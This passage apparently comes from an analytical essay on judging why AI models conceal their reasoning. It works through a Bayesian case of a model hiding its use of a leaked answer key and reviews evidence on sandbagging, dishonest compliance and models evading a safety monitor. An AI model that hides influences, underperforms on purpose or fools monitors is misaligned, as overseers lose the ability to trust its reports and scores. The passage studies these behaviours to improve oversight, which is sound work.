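- The model writes in its thinking that it will go with the key, but leaves this out of its answer.
- It mentions the key more often after the evaluator tells it that an admission won't affect its score or its release.
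- It mentions the key less often when the file is labelled as stolen than when it is labelled as a teacher's notes.

| Cause | Prior | Reason in thinking only | More disclosure when safe | Less disclosure when discreditable | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic withholding | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0384 | 39% |
| Trained non-disclosure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0600 | 61% |
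| Inability to report | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.3% |

The products add up to 0.0987. Dividing each one by that total gives the posterior, the probability of each cause given all three results.

The results nearly rule out inability. The first result contributes most, lowering the probability from 50% to 3% on its own, because a model that has written down its reason can reread it. The likelihood of 0.02 allows for the possibility that the evaluator misread the reasoning or that the written reason wasn't the real one.

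The three results don't settle the motive. Together, they are only 2.56 times as probable under strategic withholding as under trained non-disclosure, which the prior favoured by four to one. The second result barely distinguishes the two (0.6 against 0.5), because a model with a trained habit of denying misconduct may also answer more openly once the question no longer sounds like an accusation.

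### How the result depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. These figures are illustrative too.

| Change | Strategic | Trained | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 61% | 0.3% |
| Priors of 30%, 30% and 40% | 72% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Priors of 1%, 49% and 50% | 5% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Priors of 2%, 8% and 90% | 38% | 59% | 2.7% |
| Third result adds nothing to the second | 28% | 71% | 0.6% |
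| First result has a likelihood of 0.3 under inability | 37% | 58% | 4.4% |

The probability that the model cannot report its reasons stays below 5% throughout, even for an evaluator who began 90% sure of it. The conclusion about motive depends mostly on the prior. If the evaluator had started with 14% for strategic withholding instead of 10%, and 4 percentage points lower for trained non-disclosure, the two would have ended up equally likely.

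Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the results are independent of each other given the cause. That is doubtful for the second and third results, since both depend on how bad an admission looks. A habit triggered by accusing words could easily produce both, and the evaluator would then have counted one piece of evidence twice. Dependence can also affect one cause more than another. If a model with such a habit always produced both results or neither, and the other figures stayed the same, the probability of strategic withholding would fall to 24%.

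The last row of the table covers careless measurement, such as a keyword search with many accidental matches. Such measurement would raise the probability of the first result well above 0.02 if the model cannot report its reasons.

The priors can be roughly compared with real data. Under the original assumptions, the reason should appear only in the thinking in about 33% of such cases. Young found this pattern in 62.7% of cases in which models followed an answer key obtained without permission. If the likelihoods were right, inability could account for only about 2% of cases at that rate. Young's keyword counts are probably inflated and the likelihoods are guesses, so the 2% figure isn't an estimate of how common inability is. But the comparison suggests that 50% is a high prior for inability when the influence is a hint in plain text.

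Better likelihoods would have to come from many models whose true causes researchers already know. The auditing games come closest to this, but Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of detectives are too few to estimate how often any method works.

To learn more about the model's motive, the evaluator needs a test whose result would be much more likely under one of the two remaining causes than under the other. One such test might be to change the consequences of disclosure in a situation unlike anything in the model's training. Suppose the model would become more open 60% of the time if it were withholding strategically and 15% of the time if it were following a habit. The probability of strategic withholding would then rise from 39% to 72% if the model became more open, and fall to 23% if it did not.

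### What each verdict calls for

If the model can't report its reasons, more questions will only produce more invented explanations, and honesty training may make them sound more candid. The overseer should instead change the suspected factor and run the model again, as the evaluator did by removing the answer key.

The measurement has to be close to the behaviour in question. Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios from a description of each test, measured how models behaved in them, and used the results to predict behaviour in the real test. The average correlation was only +0.14, although it reached +0.56 for blackmail and similar acts. Showing the scenario writer the real test questions didn't help. An overseer who can't recreate the original situation may learn little from a similar one.

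If training has taught a model not to disclose its reasons, the model still has the information, so better questions may be enough. The overseer can avoid the wording that triggers the habit, ask outside the usual chat format, or ask about the particular factor and include controls for false confessions. Retraining may also work, as it did for models that learned to stop denying injected concepts. The overseer should test the retrained model on decisions with known causes, because rewarding admissions can also teach a model to admit to things that never happened.

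Strategic withholding casts doubt on a model's other self-reports and on its test scores. A model that hides its use of an answer key to protect its score may hide other things for the same reason. It may also have cheated on some tests and deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous skills, so some scores may be too high and others too low. The overseer should recheck earlier conclusions that relied on the model's self-reports or assumed it was trying its best, and give it less freedom in the meantime.

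Retraining is risky here because penalising the lies that the overseer caught may teach the model which lies get caught. Capability tests are easier to repair, because the overseer can train the model on a correct demonstration of the test itself, as in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues also tried a looser substitute, training the models not to refuse requests, but it neither removed nor revealed the sandbagging.

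### What a wrong verdict costs

| Verdict | Real cause | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Strategic withholding | The overseer goes on trusting the model's other reports and its test scores |
| Inability | Trained non-disclosure | The overseer pays for outside measurements when a better question would have done |
| Trained non-disclosure | Strategic withholding | Retraining may teach better concealment, and the problem appears solved |
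| Trained non-disclosure | Inability | The model learns to give confessions that have nothing behind them |
| Strategic withholding | Trained non-disclosure | The overseer throws away usable reports and restricts a model that needed retraining |
| Strategic withholding | Inability | The overseer looks for a motive that doesn't exist and may extract a false confession |

If overseers often flag honest models, developers will also start ignoring the flags. A developer who followed the team's advice after the first phase of the auditing game would have held back three benign models and deployed a sandbagger.

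The most probable cause isn't always the one to act on. In the worked case, strategic withholding has a probability of 39%. Treating the model as a concealer is better if trusting a concealer would do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as restricting an honest model (61 divided by 39). Misplaced trust probably wouldn't do that much harm if the model helps students revise. If the model checks other models for safety problems, the harm could be hundreds of times greater, and then even a 5% chance of concealment would justify precautions.

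The auditing game had a stricter standard. To win, the team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, and each benign model no more than 50%. Under those rules, a probability of 39% would clear the model. That is a sensible way to score an auditing team, but an overseer who used it to decide what to deploy would be accepting a large risk.

An overseer can take some precautions without reaching a verdict. In the worked case, the overseer can delete the answer key and rerun the test, which gives a usable score whatever the model's motive was.

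### How developers use the evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a test much like the worked case. The model was given coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into files it could read, for instance in a newer release of the same software package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Three other recent Claude models had higher rates and three had lower ones, though the sample was too small to distinguish Mythos 5.1 from the lower three.

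The test checks only whether the model's final message credits the source, so it can't show why the model left the source out. Some omissions may be innocent, just as a programmer who finds a fix in an old version of the code might reuse it without thinking it needed mentioning. Anthropic could narrow down the cause by telling the model beforehand to name its sources, then checking whether its thinking mentions the leak.

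Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does use the model's reasoning to interpret its dishonesty. On the MASK benchmark, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to follow system prompts asking it to claim, for example, that the moon landing was faked. In its thinking, it recognised that the claim was false and gave the request being "low-harm" as one reason for complying. This is good evidence that the model knew the claim was false. It is weaker evidence that the low harm was why it complied, since the sentences about survival in the blackmail test had almost no effect on what models did.

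The card also gives a reason to be careful with such reasoning. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what they write in their thinking, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. In one test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor, another Claude model, suspicious. Mythos 5.1 succeeded about 25% of the time when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and 16–17% of the time when it could. Reading the reasoning helped, but most of the successful deceptions would have worked anyway. With its best prompt, the model did about equally well with its thinking switched off, so a monitor can't rely on the plan appearing in the model's thinking.

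Self-reports appear mainly in the card's assessment of the model's welfare. In automated interviews, Mythos 5.1 very consistently rated its circumstances as mildly positive. Its most frequent concern was whether its self-reports were valid, since it might be answering positively only because of its training. The worry is reasonable, but the model could also have learned to express it from its training, so it doesn't make the other answers more or less believable.

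To check for sandbagging, Anthropic had a grader model read 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological skills and 300 from tests of hacking. The chemical and biological transcripts came from a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, because the normal version tends to refuse such questions. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for considering or performing sandbagging. One scored higher for strange behaviour, but it had turned into gibberish.

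If the grader recognised sandbagging whenever it occurred, 500 clean transcripts would make it very unlikely that the model sandbagged on more than about 0.6% of those questions. But nobody knows how often the grader would recognise it, and in the auditing game, people reading transcripts missed models that imitated weaker ones. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. If the audit would catch half of all sandbagging models and never accuse an honest one, a clean result lowers that probability to about 5%. If it would catch only one in ten, the probability falls only to about 9%.

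### What the documents claim when tests find nothing

Anthropic makes only modest claims for its sandbagging audit, which it calls "lightweight." It says it "generally did not see any signs of sandbagging" that would have affected the results. It also warns that a clever enough model could fool the whole alignment assessment by hiding its intentions or abilities.

Overall risk assessments go further, because they have to turn findings like these into a judgement about what the model is like. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, on the grounds that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties" and that its observed covert capabilities "do not reduce our confidence" in the assessment compared with earlier models. Covert capabilities are, roughly, the abilities a model would need to undermine oversight on purpose.

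These abilities matter because an evaluator can treat a clean result as good news only if the model would have had trouble faking it. In its February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was unable to undermine its own alignment assessment. The evidence included how faithful the model's written reasoning was and whether it could hide messages in ordinary text. Anthropic's first general risk report, published the same month, has the same structure. In both reports, Anthropic also considers whether sandbagging could have distorted the evidence that the model's abilities were limited.

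By August, the argument had a similar basis but more caveats. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. The first two limitations it lists are that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

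Anthropic has also raised its overall risk rating. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview very low, though higher than for its predecessors. In September's card for Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Tests for sandbagging hadn't found any in the meantime. A clean test result should be just as open to revision when uncertainty grows.

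Outside evaluators have limited means of checking these claims. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers working on those terms can find gaps in an argument, but they can't vary the stakes or retrain the model to see what it has left out.

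Models' ability to recognise tests is a growing problem for all of this evidence. In an audit of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model rated 43% of transcripts as showing that the model privately took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

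None of the published verdicts comes with likelihoods like those in the worked case. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold. He still thinks the decisions are usually good, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. Made-up likelihoods wouldn't improve on "vibes", but a developer could state what result would have changed its verdict and how often its audit catches models it has deliberately trained to sandbag.

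### Whether to use self-reports at all

The best argument for ignoring what models say about themselves is Blandfort and Pawar's finding that other models' behaviour is a far better guide. The errors in self-reports also tended to flatter the model, so a developer who gave self-reports even a little weight would tend to underestimate harmful behaviour. And a model that was strategically withholding something would give its most convincing self-reports on the subjects where the developer most needed the truth.

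The argument is weaker in practice than it looks. Blandfort and Pawar point out that developers turn to self-reports for situations they can't easily measure, such as long tasks involving many tools or people. In those situations, other models' behaviour may not be available either. The form of the question also matters. When the researchers asked a model directly how it would behave, its answers barely correlated with its behaviour (+0.04), but when they described two situations and asked in which one it would be more likely to do something, the correlation was +0.22. Most of that improvement may come from general knowledge about AI assistants, but such knowledge is still useful to a developer who only wants to know where to look for problems.

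An admission can also be much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a model admits to a hidden influence in 10% of cases where there was one and in 2% of cases where there wasn't. If an evaluator began with a 10% suspicion, an admission would raise it to about 36%, while a denial would lower it only to about 9%. The admission would justify an experiment to check it, but the denial would change the estimate too little for a developer to cite it as evidence of safety.

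Self-reports are also useful as evidence of behaviour, even if no one believes them. In the worked case, the evaluator did not need to believe the model's explanation for choosing D. Two of the three results came from comparing how often the model mentioned the key under different conditions. A developer who had stopped asking models for their reasons could not have obtained either result.
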